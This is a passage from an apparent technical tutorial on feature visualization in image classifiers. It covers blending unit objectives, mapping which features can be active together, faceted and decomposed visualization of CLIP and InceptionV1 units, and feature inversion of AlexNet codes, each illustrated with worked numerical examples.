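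To see why, suppose again that each image is a single number, with $z_1$ maximizing $-(z_1 - 1)^2$ and $z_2$ maximizing $-(z_2 + 1)^2$. Optimized separately, they reach 1 and −1, and they could still reach those values with a shared component. With a penalty of $\lambda(z_1 - z_2)^2$, the best values are $1/(1 + 2\lambda)$ and its negative, or 0.5 and −0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$. In the same way, the penalty keeps the image with weights (1, 0) from showing the first unit alone, and the whole series understates the difference between the units. The effect is especially direct in Lucid's example, because mixed4a contains both target units.

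Olah and colleagues used both a shared parameterization and an alignment penalty for the interpolations in *Feature Visualization*, so even the images at the two ends may contain traces of the other unit. According to Lucent's documentation, however, a shared parameterization works well by itself, and the alignment function "may just be obsolete."

### Larger groups of units

The same formula extends to any number of targets, $J = \sum_k w_k J_k$, which can be different kinds of objectives. Xplique's *Feature Visualization* page combines a class logit with weight 1, a whole layer with weight 3 and a channel with weight −5, which suppresses the channel. These weights only demonstrate the software. They don't show how much each objective matters, because the three have different natural scales. The sample code passes only the logit to the optimizer, apparently by mistake, so anyone who copies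 it will get an ordinary class image.

The more units a sum contains, the less its image shows about any one of them. The direction that adds $n$ channels equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of their axes. The angle is 45 degrees for two channels, 66 for six, and 87 for all 512 channels of mixed4b. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interpolation covers a few directions, while a real image involves hundreds.

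One way to choose the group is to take the neurons behind a single prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) visualize such neurons in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, using integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class's logit. This method multiplies a neuron's activation by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that activation as all the activations rise from zero to their actual values. If the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, each neuron's contribution is its activation times its weight. For instance, activations of (4, 1, 3) with weights of (0.5, 3, −1) contribute 2, 3 and −3, so the least active neuron adds the most to the logit.

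The method keeps the six largest contributors and optimizes an image to maximize the sum of their activations. It then searches for short descriptions that match that image. For a photograph of a cat, this method returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that describes the whole picture returned "cushions".

Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test whether the optimized images preserved the original predictions. They repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons. The table shows how often the classifier gave the optimized image the same class as the photograph.

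| Classifier | Six neurons | Six autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The high scores are partly a result of the method, which chooses neurons that raise the logit and then activates them strongly. The failure of raw neurons in the two transformers is more informative. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute it to features being spread over many neurons, which fits the results with autoencoder features.

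The optimized image can preserve the photograph's predicted class without reproducing everything behind the prediction. For the ViT with autoencoder features, the logits for the two images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44. The sum also weights all six activations equally, regardless of their contributions, so a neuron with large activations can dominate.

### What a blended picture can prove

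A blended picture shows that the optimizer found a compromise between two objectives, but not that the network computes anything with the pair. The optimizer will return a picture for the sum of any two units, including two that no later unit combines.

Competition between two units isn't evidence that they are unrelated. Units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads would compete for the same pixels, but a later unit could add their activations to recognize a dog facing either way.

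Whether the network uses two units together is a question about what happens after them. One can remove each unit, then both, and compare the effects on the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines the interaction as

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect of intervening on a set of neurons. If the effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. For groups of 12 neurons, the study measured all 4,096 subsets.

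*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example with larger components, two early feed-forward layers of the language model GPT-2 small. Removing one layer lowered the model's preference for correct answers by 0.374, and removing the other lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction occurs because one layer partly compensates when the other is missing.

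Interactions can also be small. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of 16 features from three language models and predicted how the subsets would rank by their effect. Adding up single-feature effects gave an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured order. Including pairwise effects raised the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task, but only to an average of 0.996.

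Vision researchers have other ways to find units that work together. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) estimates how much of a class score in VGG16 passes through a chosen series of channels, one in each of several layers. For CLIP, OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* page describes training a linear classifier that uses only a few units, then reading its weights to see which units combine for an ImageNet class. The weights show which units the added classifier uses, and a blended image can help explain what those units respond to.

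## Which features can be active at the same time?

Two units may rarely be active in the same photograph because the things they respond to rarely appear together, or because no image can activate both. In their study of feature combinations, Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the first case with a generated picture of a "broccoli elephant". People recognize both the broccoli and the elephant in it, though no such animal exists. For the second case, they imagine one feature that equals $x$ and another that equals $-x$. Whenever one is positive the other is negative, so they can't both be active.

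Correlation across photographs doesn't show whether two units can be strongly active at the same time. Suppose two units have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four photographs, so their correlation is zero. Both units might reach 1 in some other image, or they might always satisfy $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$, in which case they can't both exceed 0.71.

A network may depend on some features not occurring together. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4c that detects cars. The next layer has no dedicated car unit and spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. The paper argues that this superposition works as long as cars and dogs don't occur together.

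The answer can also depend on whether the two units are read at the same position. The two filters in the earlier six-pixel example measure opposite contrasts, so they can't both be positive at one position. But if one pair of pixels is (0, 1) and another is (1, 0), each filter's output after ReLU averages 0.5 over the two pairs, so both channels are active in the same image.

### Why weighted sums miss some combinations

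Each image produces a pair of activations $(a, b)$. The outer boundary of the pairs that images can produce shows how much one activation must fall for the other to rise. Maximizing a weighted sum, $w_1 a + w_2 b$, finds the pair on this boundary that lies furthest in the direction $(w_1, w_2)$. The interpolations in *Feature Visualization* use such sums.

The table compares three possible limits, with both activations scaled to a maximum of 1. The last column uses the dot-times-cosine objective with a power of 4 and a target at 45 degrees, halfway between the two axes.

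| Limit | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.6, 0.4) | Target at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.83, 0.55) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| $a + b = 1$ | Every point ties | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} = 1$ | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The best pair moves smoothly along the circular limit as the weights change. On the straight limit, the best pair is at an endpoint whenever the weights are unequal. The third limit curves inward, and the best pair is never in its middle, whatever the weights. If the weights add up to 1, the pair (0.25, 0.25) always scores 0.25, while the better endpoint scores at least 0.5. A series of images made with different weights would therefore jump from one unit to the other, even though some image activates both.

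Engineers have the same problem when a design has competing goals. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for such problems, attributes the weighted-sum method to Zadeh (1963) and calls a trade-off "supported" if some weighted sum can find it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which weights can recover every best trade-off. Restated for maximization, the condition applies to the set of all reachable pairs plus every pair that is lower in one or both values. If a straight line between any two points in this set stays inside it, each point on the limit can be found with some choice of weights. The circular and straight limits meet this condition, but the inward one doesn't. Weighted sums find only the extreme solutions in that case, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

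*An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) points out that evenly spaced weights may give unevenly spaced results, even when weights can reach every point. For example, if the limit is $a^{1.2} + b^{1.2} = 1$, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) moves the best pair $(a, b)$ from 45 degrees to 7.5 degrees, which skips most of the combinations between an equal mix and $a$ alone.

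The dot-times-cosine objective avoids this by specifying the ratio of the two activations. On the inward limit, (0.25, 0.25) points exactly along the 45-degree target and scores 0.354. The endpoint (1, 0) has a larger dot product, 0.707, but its cosine is also 0.707, so raising the cosine to a power of 4 reduces the endpoint's score to 0.177. The power must be above 2 for (0.25, 0.25) to score higher than the endpoint. At 2 their scores are equal, and at 1 the endpoint scores higher, with 0.5.

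The result can still differ from the target angle. On the straight limit with a power of 4, a target at 30 degrees gives a best pair at about 26 degrees, because an angle slightly off the target allows a longer vector.

### Feature combination plots

Hamblin and colleagues used this objective in an August 2024 poster to map how pairs of InceptionV1 units can activate together. They first ran a sample of ImageNet photographs through the network and picked pairs whose correlation in activation was the highest, lowest or closest to zero in their layer.

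After scaling each unit by its separate maximum, they optimized images toward 60 target angles, evenly spaced around the full circle, with a power of 4:

$$v_\theta = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta) .$$

The targets are 6 degrees apart. At 0 degrees the optimization maximizes the first unit alone, at 45 degrees it maximizes both units equally, and at 225 degrees it makes both as negative as possible. Hamblin and colleagues ran the whole series from each of five different noise images, for a total of 300 optimizations per pair.

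Their plots have one unit on each axis. A gray cloud shows the activations from photographs, and a dot at each angle shows the best of the five results. A red loop surrounds the origin, and its distance from the origin at each angle represents the average score over the five starts. If only one start in five reaches a combination, the dot will be far from the origin while the loop stays close to it, which would suggest that the combination is possible but hard to find.

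The two most strongly anti-correlated units in conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, respond to gratings (parallel stripes) in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely activated both units, and optimization could hardly activate both either. The loop collapsed toward the origin in the quadrant where both activations should have been positive, but not in the other three. Other anti-correlated pairs showed no such collapse, so a negative correlation alone doesn't mean two units are incompatible.

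Two pairs with zero correlation also differed from each other. In one, the units competed linearly, so that raising one lowered the other in proportion, as on the straight limit above. In the other, both could be strongly active with little loss. Hamblin and colleagues compare these limits to curves of the form

$$|a|^p + |b|^p = 1 .$$

When the two activations are equal, each reaches 0.5 at $p = 1$, 0.71 at $p = 2$ and 0.92 at $p = 8$. They say the second pair has a much higher $p$ than the first.

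These are a few chosen examples from one network, so they don't show how common each pattern is. A complete survey would take a lot of compute. The 512 channels of mixed4a form 130,816 pairs, so 300 optimizations per pair would add up to about 39 million runs.

### What a failed search can prove

An image that strongly activates both units proves that they can be active at the same time. Failing to find such an image is much weaker evidence that the combination is impossible, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum or stall if a high cosine power makes the gradients weak.

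The number of starts can affect how difficult the optimization appears, as in Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's experiment on monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018). They recorded from sites in the visual area V4 and fitted a model based on AlexNet to predict each site's response. They then optimized images either to activate one site as much as possible or to activate it while keeping all the other recorded sites at their baseline. They counted a search as a failure if it found no image that the model predicted would activate the target site more than noise did.

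| | Monkey M, one site | Monkey M, others at baseline | Monkey N, one site | Monkey N, others at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed searches | 4% | 35% | 6% | 29% |
| Sites driven beyond their maximum for 640 ordinary images | 64% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Keeping the other sites quiet seems to have made the task much harder, but Bashivan and colleagues ran the single-site search from five starting images and the joint search from only one, so part of the gap may come from the number of attempts. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), a later version of the work, describes the independent control of V4 sites as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

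The image prior can also rule out a combination. Hamblin and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues for the constraints on their images. Fel and colleagues' method treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phase, which determines where the light and dark bands fall. The optimizer can rearrange the bands but can't increase the total contrast at a particular orientation and spacing. Two grating detectors might need more contrast at their preferred orientations than this allows.

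*Feature Accentuation* (2024) found that this constraint can be too strict in a related task, which starts from a photograph and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it. Fixing the wave strengths to those of the photograph made the images slightly noisier and lowered their contrast. For InceptionV1, the paper used a version that lets the strengths vary. The prior is unlikely to explain everything in the combination plots, because other anti-correlated pairs could be activated together. But it could still have prevented the two gratings from being activated together.

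One could repeat the failed search with several priors, with no prior, and from many more starts, including the finished images from neighboring angles. Without a prior, the result would probably look like noise, but it would still count if it activated both units. If even a search without a prior failed from hundreds of starts, it would be much more plausible that no image activates both.

The weights can sometimes settle the matter without a search. Suppose two units read from the same two earlier detectors, whose outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never negative because they have passed through ReLU:

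$$u_1 = 2h_1 - 3h_2, \qquad u_2 = 2h_2 - 3h_1, \qquad u_1 + u_2 = -(h_1 + h_2) .$$

The sum is never positive, so the two units can't both be active. Either can be active alone, and $h = (1, 1)$ makes both negative. This is the same pattern as in the grating plot, where only the quadrant with two positive values collapsed. If the units had been opposites, like $x$ and $-x$, the quadrant with two negative values would have collapsed too.

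More generally, if the two units' weights on each shared input sum to zero or less, $u_1 + u_2$ can't exceed the sum of their biases for any image. This is easy to check because each conv2d2 unit has only 576 weights (64 channels at 3 × 3 positions). A real pair may not meet the condition for every input, but any inputs that fail it come from the earlier channels that could help activate both units.

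Hamblin and colleagues noticed that the collapsed quadrant is the one in which both values pass through the next ReLU, and they suggest that the network learned to prevent this combination because it would cause errors later. Mutual inhibition occurs elsewhere in InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right that inhibit each other over several layers before later units combine them. For the gratings, the plot can't show why the limit exists. Strong inhibitory weights would explain how the network prevents joint activation, and editing those weights would show whether joint activation causes errors.

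Brain recordings suggest that optimization can identify which combinations of activity are easier to produce, but is less reliable for predicting how far the activity can change. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to push the activity of about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, along a chosen direction while limiting changes in other directions. Their network model predicted that some directions were much more "available" than others, with average changes from about 4 to 10 standard deviations. In four experiments on combinations of sites, the recordings largely confirmed the model's ranking, but the typical change was only 2.7 standard deviations.

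### Decomposed feature visualization

A unit may also combine several features from the previous layer, each at a different position. An ordinary optimized image shows them all at once, so it can be hard to tell how each contributes. Chris Olah proposed separating them with decomposed feature visualization in *Research: Neuron Mechanics*, an open note in the Lucid library's code repository. This method first optimizes the activations of an earlier hidden layer instead of the image, then makes a separate image for each part of the result, such as the activation vector at each position.

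When the two layers are adjacent, the unit's pre-ReLU value is

$$u = \sum_p w_p \cdot h_p + b ,$$

where $h_p$ is the earlier layer's activation vector at position $p$ and $w_p$ holds the unit's weights there. The gradient with respect to $h_p$ is just $w_p$. Each small picture is therefore a direction image for the weights at one position, which is why the note says the method can be thought of as visualizing the weights.

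Olah's example is the car detector in mixed4c, which applies a 5 × 5 filter. The pictures for the top half of the filter show car windows, and those for the bottom half show wheels. Suppose a simpler filter has only two positions, one above the other, and reads from a window channel and a wheel channel. Its weights for those channels are (2, −1) at the top and (−1, 2) at the bottom. A window above a wheel scores 4, while a wheel above a window scores −2. Adding the weights over positions gives (1, 1), which shows that the unit uses both features but not that their order matters.

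A unit with a 1 × 1 filter reads from a single position, so the method has little to separate, and Olah notes that it doesn't work well there. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) published a version of the car picture in *Visualizing Weights* and pointed out that a single image for each position can't show that the position responds to several very different things.

They also warn about combining weights across several layers. Researchers often do this in InceptionV1 because many of its filters read from a narrow layer that compresses the previous block's channels. The usual shortcut multiplies the weights together and ignores the ReLU in between, which can hide an interaction completely. For example, a unit that detects any difference between $a$ and $b$ could compute

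$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) = |a - b| .$$

Without the ReLUs, the two terms cancel and the unit seems to ignore both inputs. Voss and colleagues found this problem in unit 345 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in either order. Judging by the combined weights, fine patterns two layers back had almost no effect on the unit, but they excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Calculating the gradient for particular images can reveal these context-dependent effects.

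Optimizing a hidden layer may also yield activations that no image can produce, because the optimizer can change the activation vectors at all 25 positions of the car filter independently, while their receptive fields overlap in the image. To check, one can optimize an image toward all 25 vectors at once and compare its activations with the target.

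## How can the image be steered to one facet of a unit?

Many units respond to several kinds of image, or facets. For example, the "grocery store" logit of an ImageNet classifier has to be high for both rows of produce and storefronts. Maximizing such a unit often produces either a muddle of several facets or a clear picture of one. Goh and colleagues suspect that mutual inhibition determines which result appears. If the pathways for two facets suppress each other, as they do for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1, an image may score better with only one of them.

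In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the photographs that activate a unit into clusters, then started one optimization per cluster from the average of 15 of its photographs. Olah and colleagues instead added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another.

Choosing a starting image and adding a diversity term both give limited control over which facet appears. When Nguyen and colleagues started from an image of a stuffed or cut-open bell pepper, the optimization produced a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, it produced a yellow dog from both a white photocopier and a truck. A diversity term can bring out several facets, but the researcher can't choose which.

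### The faceted objective

Goh's method, faceted feature visualization, puts the choice of facet into the objective. Write the unit's value as $f(g(\mathbf{x}))$, where $g(\mathbf{x})$ holds the activations of a lower layer and $f$ is the part of the network between that layer and the unit. The researcher collects images with a common theme, such as faces, and trains a linear probe on the lower layer to tell them from generic natural images. The probe's weights form a vector $w$, as they do for a concept activation vector. The researcher then maximizes

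$$J = f(g(\mathbf{x})) + w \cdot \big( g(\mathbf{x}) \odot \nabla f(g(\mathbf{x})) \big),$$

where $\odot$ again multiplies two lists entry by entry.

As in the search for maximally tense images, the product $g \odot \nabla f$ estimates, to first order, how much each component contributes to the unit. The second term of $J$ therefore applies the probe to each component's contribution rather than its activation.

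For example, take a lower layer with three components, where $g = (2, 1, 3)$, $\nabla f = (1, 0, 0.5)$ and $w = (0.5, 4, 1)$.

| Component | Activation | Gradient | Contribution | Probe weight | Weight × contribution | Weight × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 2.5 | 8 |

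The faceted term is 2.5. The simpler term $w \cdot g$ is 8, and half of it comes from the second component, which has no effect on the unit. That component might respond to skin, which is a good sign of a face, and maximizing $w \cdot g$ would then fill the image with skin.

The difference is easier to see if $f$ is linear, with $f = c \cdot g$. The faceted objective then becomes

$$J = \sum_i (1 + w_i)\,c_i\,g_i ,$$

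which is a direction objective in the lower layer. It takes the unit's own weights and strengthens those that fit the theme. In the example, the weights change from (1, 0, 0.5) to (1.5, 0, 1). With the simpler term they would be $c + w = (1.5, 4, 1.5)$, so the optimizer would push hardest on the component that doesn't affect the unit.

Goh and colleagues tried both versions and found that the faceted one gave "far higher quality" images. They believe the gradient acts as a filter, reducing the weight of components that don't contribute to the unit, and the example shows why this is plausible. They also found that using contributions instead of activations dramatically improved the diversity term. They gave no scores or ratings for either comparison, so both rest on judgments by eye.

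The filter can also fail when the current image doesn't yet activate the theme's pathway. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(g_2 - 1)$, so either component can activate it, and the current image gives $g = (3, 0.5)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$. If the theme corresponds to $g_2$, the faceted term is zero and doesn't raise $g_2$, even though the unit would respond if $g_2$ exceeded 1. The simpler term would raise $g_2$ past this threshold. One could therefore begin with the simpler term, or with a photograph of the theme, and switch to the faceted term once the pathway is active.

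Two negative weights can also combine into a positive one. If a component inhibits the unit ($c_i = -1$) and is typical of images without the theme ($w_i = -2$), its weight in the faceted objective is $(1 - 2)(-1) = 1$. The optimizer then strengthens the component, even though it suppresses the unit and counts against the theme. Leaving negative contributions out of the second term would prevent this.

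### Facets of units in CLIP

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image network is a scaled-up ResNet-50. Units in its last convolutional layer often respond to photographs, drawings and written words about the same subject. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from this layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. They had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and don't know why.

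OpenAI's announcement of the work shows units under the labels text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature, along with "any". The theme images came partly from public datasets. Goh and colleagues used SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, for architecture, indoor scenes and nature. For faces, they mixed FairFace, which balances race, gender and age, with Flickr-Faces-HQ. They also based a pose facet on the labeled boxes around objects in VOC2012.

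The clearest results are for units that respond to emotions. Images steered toward faces show expressions that match the unit's emotion, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. These units also respond to words, so an unsteered image could easily mix letters with parts of faces.

An early image for a unit that responds to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers didn't recognize and learned was the name of a South African television drama. They don't say whether they had steered this image toward text, but the word is good evidence about the unit either way, because nobody could have chosen it in advance.

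### Separating the unit from the theme

When an image is steered toward faces, the appearance of a face is weak evidence that the unit responds to faces. In a deep network, most lower-layer components affect most units at least slightly, so the filter rarely blocks a theme completely, and large probe weights can amplify a tiny contribution. The formula has no separate coefficient for the facet term, so the balance between unit and theme depends on the size of $w$, which depends on how strongly the researcher regularizes the probe.

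Details that the theme leaves open are more informative about the unit. The same face probe can't explain why one unit's image shows a smiling face and another's a crying one. To find out how much the probe adds, one can use it on units that seem unrelated to faces, such as detectors of textures or weather. If their images contain equally clear faces, the face in the original image is little evidence about the unit. Maximizing $w \cdot g$ alone would also show what a generic image of the theme looks like.

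Each finished image should then be run through the network again to measure the target unit's activation. The activation will usually be lower than on the unsteered image, because the optimizer also had to match the theme. A more useful baseline is the unit's activation on ordinary photographs of faces and on face images made for other units. If the steered image doesn't activate the unit more strongly than those do, it probably shows a generic face rather than a facet of the unit.

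Dataset examples can check the result without relying on the optimizer. For a text facet, one can print the word in plain type and measure the unit's response. For a face facet, the photographs should include moderate activations as well as the strongest. The strongest images for the CLIP unit that responds most to the word "Ghana" are mainly flags, country names and other national symbols, while its moderate activations seem to be mostly about ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top photographs might wrongly conclude that a face in the steered image came from the probe rather than the unit.

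Reference images can easily affect the result, as an experiment with a related method shows. Görgün and colleagues match the activations of an optimized image to those of real photographs. When they added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set for each class, the share of images in which a separate CLIP model recognized the intended class fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The target network still classified 99.9% of the images correctly, so a high score from that network doesn't show that everything in the image came from the target.

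Starting from the same photograph each time gives a tighter comparison. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses a diffusion model to raise or lower one unit's activation in a real image. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising a unit that earlier work had marked as misleading made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence changed a lot even though the crab changed very little. For a face facet, one could raise and lower the unit in the same portrait and see which features change.

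### Choosing the theme from the classifier's weights

Later methods make the choice of theme less arbitrary. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, use the classes that a unit supports. They study units just before the final layer, where each unit has a weight for every class, and they select the classes with the largest weights. For each class $c$, they optimize an image for

$$J = (S + \epsilon)(a_n + \gamma s_c),$$

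where $a_n$ is the unit's activation, $s_c$ is the class logit and $S$ is the similarity, according to CLIP, between the image and a text prompt that names the class. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps the class from crowding out the unit, and $\epsilon$ limits CLIP's influence.

For unit 0 of a ResNet-18, the images fell into three groups: fireboats, fountains and bridges with long diagonal lines; manhole covers and saltshakers with round holes; and animal faces, including those of Maltese dogs and orangutans. The researcher didn't have to think of these themes beforehand, but someone still had to notice what the images in each group had in common.

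This objective has the same weakness as $w \cdot g$. Other units also contribute to the class logit, so the optimizer can improve the score by drawing the class without involving the target unit. Ju and colleagues reduce the problem by hiding the parts of the finished image where the unit is weakly active. The text prompt can also add content of its own. The prompt for one class contained "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", and the image could include Donald Trump's face next to an instrument.

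They asked two groups which image they found easiest to understand.

| Group | Ordinary image | Class logit added | Class logit and CLIP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people from the general public | 17.4% | 39.9% | 42.7% |
| 8 computer vision practitioners | 3.8% | 16.3% | 80.0% |

The question gave the class name, so an image could win by showing the class clearly even if it misrepresented the unit. The results are good evidence that class information makes the images easier to read, but they don't show that the images are accurate.

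*DEXTER* (2025) learns the text prompt instead of taking it from a class. An image generator turns the prompt into a picture, and the method adjusts the prompt to increase the unit's activation. The resulting words suggest a theme that the researcher didn't supply. A single prompt may still capture only one facet, so the method doesn't replace a search for several.

### Finding facets in the contributions

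Other methods look for facets in real photographs and separate them by how much units contribute to a prediction or an activation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that many facets may activate a unit while only a few matter to the network's predictions. It therefore ranks photographs by how relevant the unit is to a prediction rather than by how active it is. *PURE* (2024) clusters photographs by which earlier units are responsible for the activation, and shows each cluster as a set of cropped photographs.

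Görgün and colleagues turn such clusters into optimized images. For hidden units, they multiply each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the target before matching it to the reference photographs. They do this for the same reason that the faceted objective uses a similar filter: in photographs of birds, grass often activates earlier channels even when the target responds only to the beak. Using a separate set of reference photographs for each cluster, they produced images of a burrito and a dog's body for channel 485 of a ResNet50, and of an abacus and a bell pepper for channel 1431.

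In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) divide the unit itself. They take the positions or tokens that activate it most and compute the contributions $W_u \odot q$ for each, where $q$ holds the previous layer's activations and $W_u$ the unit's weights. This equals $g \odot \nabla f$ when $g$ is the previous layer and $f$ is the unit's pre-ReLU value. They scale each vector of contributions to length 1 and cluster the vectors with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data. Nguyen and colleagues had to set that number by hand.

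Each cluster then becomes a subunit with a share of the original weights. Suppose the unit's weights are (2, 2, 1), a dog gives $q = (3, 0, 1)$ and an ocean gives $q = (0, 3, 1)$. The contributions are (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1). The first input contributes only for the dog, the second only for the ocean, and the third equally for both, so the method splits the third weight between them. The subunits have weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). For the dog they give 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's 7.

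The subunits add up to the original pre-ReLU value, so the split doesn't change what the network computes. A researcher can maximize one subunit with the ordinary objective, without a probe or a theme. But the method can't separate facets that reach the unit through the same inputs, for instance if an earlier unit already responds to both a person's face and their name. Bağcı and colleagues note that the image collection limits which concepts the method can find. If the collection contains no written words, no text facet will appear.

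## What does a layer keep of a given image?

Feature inversion starts from a photograph instead of a unit. A researcher runs the photograph $\mathbf{x}_0$ through a network, records every activation in one layer, and optimizes a new image until it produces nearly the same activations. Anything the new image shares with the photograph, beyond what chance or the regularizer would produce, must come from information that the layer kept.

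Write $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ for the layer's activations, often called the code of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimized

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(\mathbf{x}) - \Phi(\mathbf{x}_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(\mathbf{x}_0) \rVert^2} + \lambda R(\mathbf{x}) .$$

The division puts different layers on the same scale. If the photograph's code is (3, 4) and the new image's code is (3, 3), the squared distance is 1, and dividing it by 3² + 4² = 25 gives a first term of 0.04. If all the activations were ten times larger, the squared distance would be 100, but the first term would still be 0.04. For an image that activates nothing, the first term is 1 in any layer. Without the division, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that suits one layer could be far too strong or too weak for another.

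Inversion also has a known best score, because the photograph itself brings the first term to 0. A researcher can therefore see how far the search fell short, which isn't possible when maximizing a unit because nobody knows how high the activation could go.

### Why many images share a code

The filter (−1, 1) from the six-pixel example gives 0.4 for both the pair (0.1, 0.5) and the pair (0.4, 0.8). If we invert the code 0.4 without a penalty, each step changes the two pixels by equal and opposite amounts, so their average stays the same. A search from (0.3, 0.3) ends at (0.1, 0.5), and one from (0.6, 0.6) ends at (0.4, 0.8). With a very weak penalty on squared pixel values, both end near (−0.2, 0.2), where zero stands for gray. The overall brightness of the result therefore comes from the starting noise or the penalty, not the photograph.

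ReLU makes the set of matching images larger, because every pair whose right pixel isn't brighter gives 0.

An enormous number of images can produce the same activations in a deep layer. A color image of 227 × 227 pixels, the input size of AlexNet, contains 154,587 numbers, while AlexNet's last layer has only 1,000. A reconstruction is one sample from the images that fit those 1,000 numbers, so it helps to make several, each starting from different noise, and see what differs between them.

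### What survives at each depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs. One of their penalties kept pixel values within a normal range, and the other discouraged differences between neighboring pixels. The table shows the remaining error at two strengths of the second penalty, one 100 times the other. The error is the distance between the code of the photograph and the code of its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the codes of pairs of different test photographs.

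| Stage | Numbers in the code | Error, weak penalty | Error, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 290,400 | 10.0% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 64,896 | 14.5% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolution | 43,264 | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| Last pooling | 9,216 | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Class logits | 1,000 | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The logits had the lowest error, but their reconstructions looked least like the photographs. The error measures only how closely the reconstruction's code matches the photograph's, and a short code is easier to match. Reconstructions from the first few stages were almost exact copies. Those from the later convolutional layers were recognizable but increasingly fuzzy, and those from the fully connected layers were arrangements of similar parts. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the last two stages showed several flamingos,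 or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

In early layers, the strong penalty smooths away detail that the code contains. In deep layers, it reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the images much easier to read. With a much weaker penalty, the deep codes still matched very well, but the images hardly resembled anything natural.

*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) extended the study with random shifts during optimization and two more networks, VGG-M and VGG16. It also tested whether different reconstructions of the same photograph were equally good. For 24 photographs with 24 random starts each, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest penalty. Most of the visible variety therefore comes from what the layer does not preserve about the photograph, rather than from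 a few bad runs.

Reconstructions from deeper layers varied more. Those of a spoonbill, a wading bird, from VGG16's fifth block of convolutions had the legs in different positions. Those from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts. Reconstructions of an abstract painting kept the general texture, but the edges, corners and colored patches were in different places each time.

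Multiplying both codes by a mask of zeros and ones before comparing them can also restrict the objective to part of a layer. AlexNet's early filters form two separate groups. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group alone, one gave mostly color and the other mostly sharp edges and brightness. They also inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer and found that these sometimes depend on a much smaller area of the image than their theoretical receptive field.

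### Training a network to do the inversion

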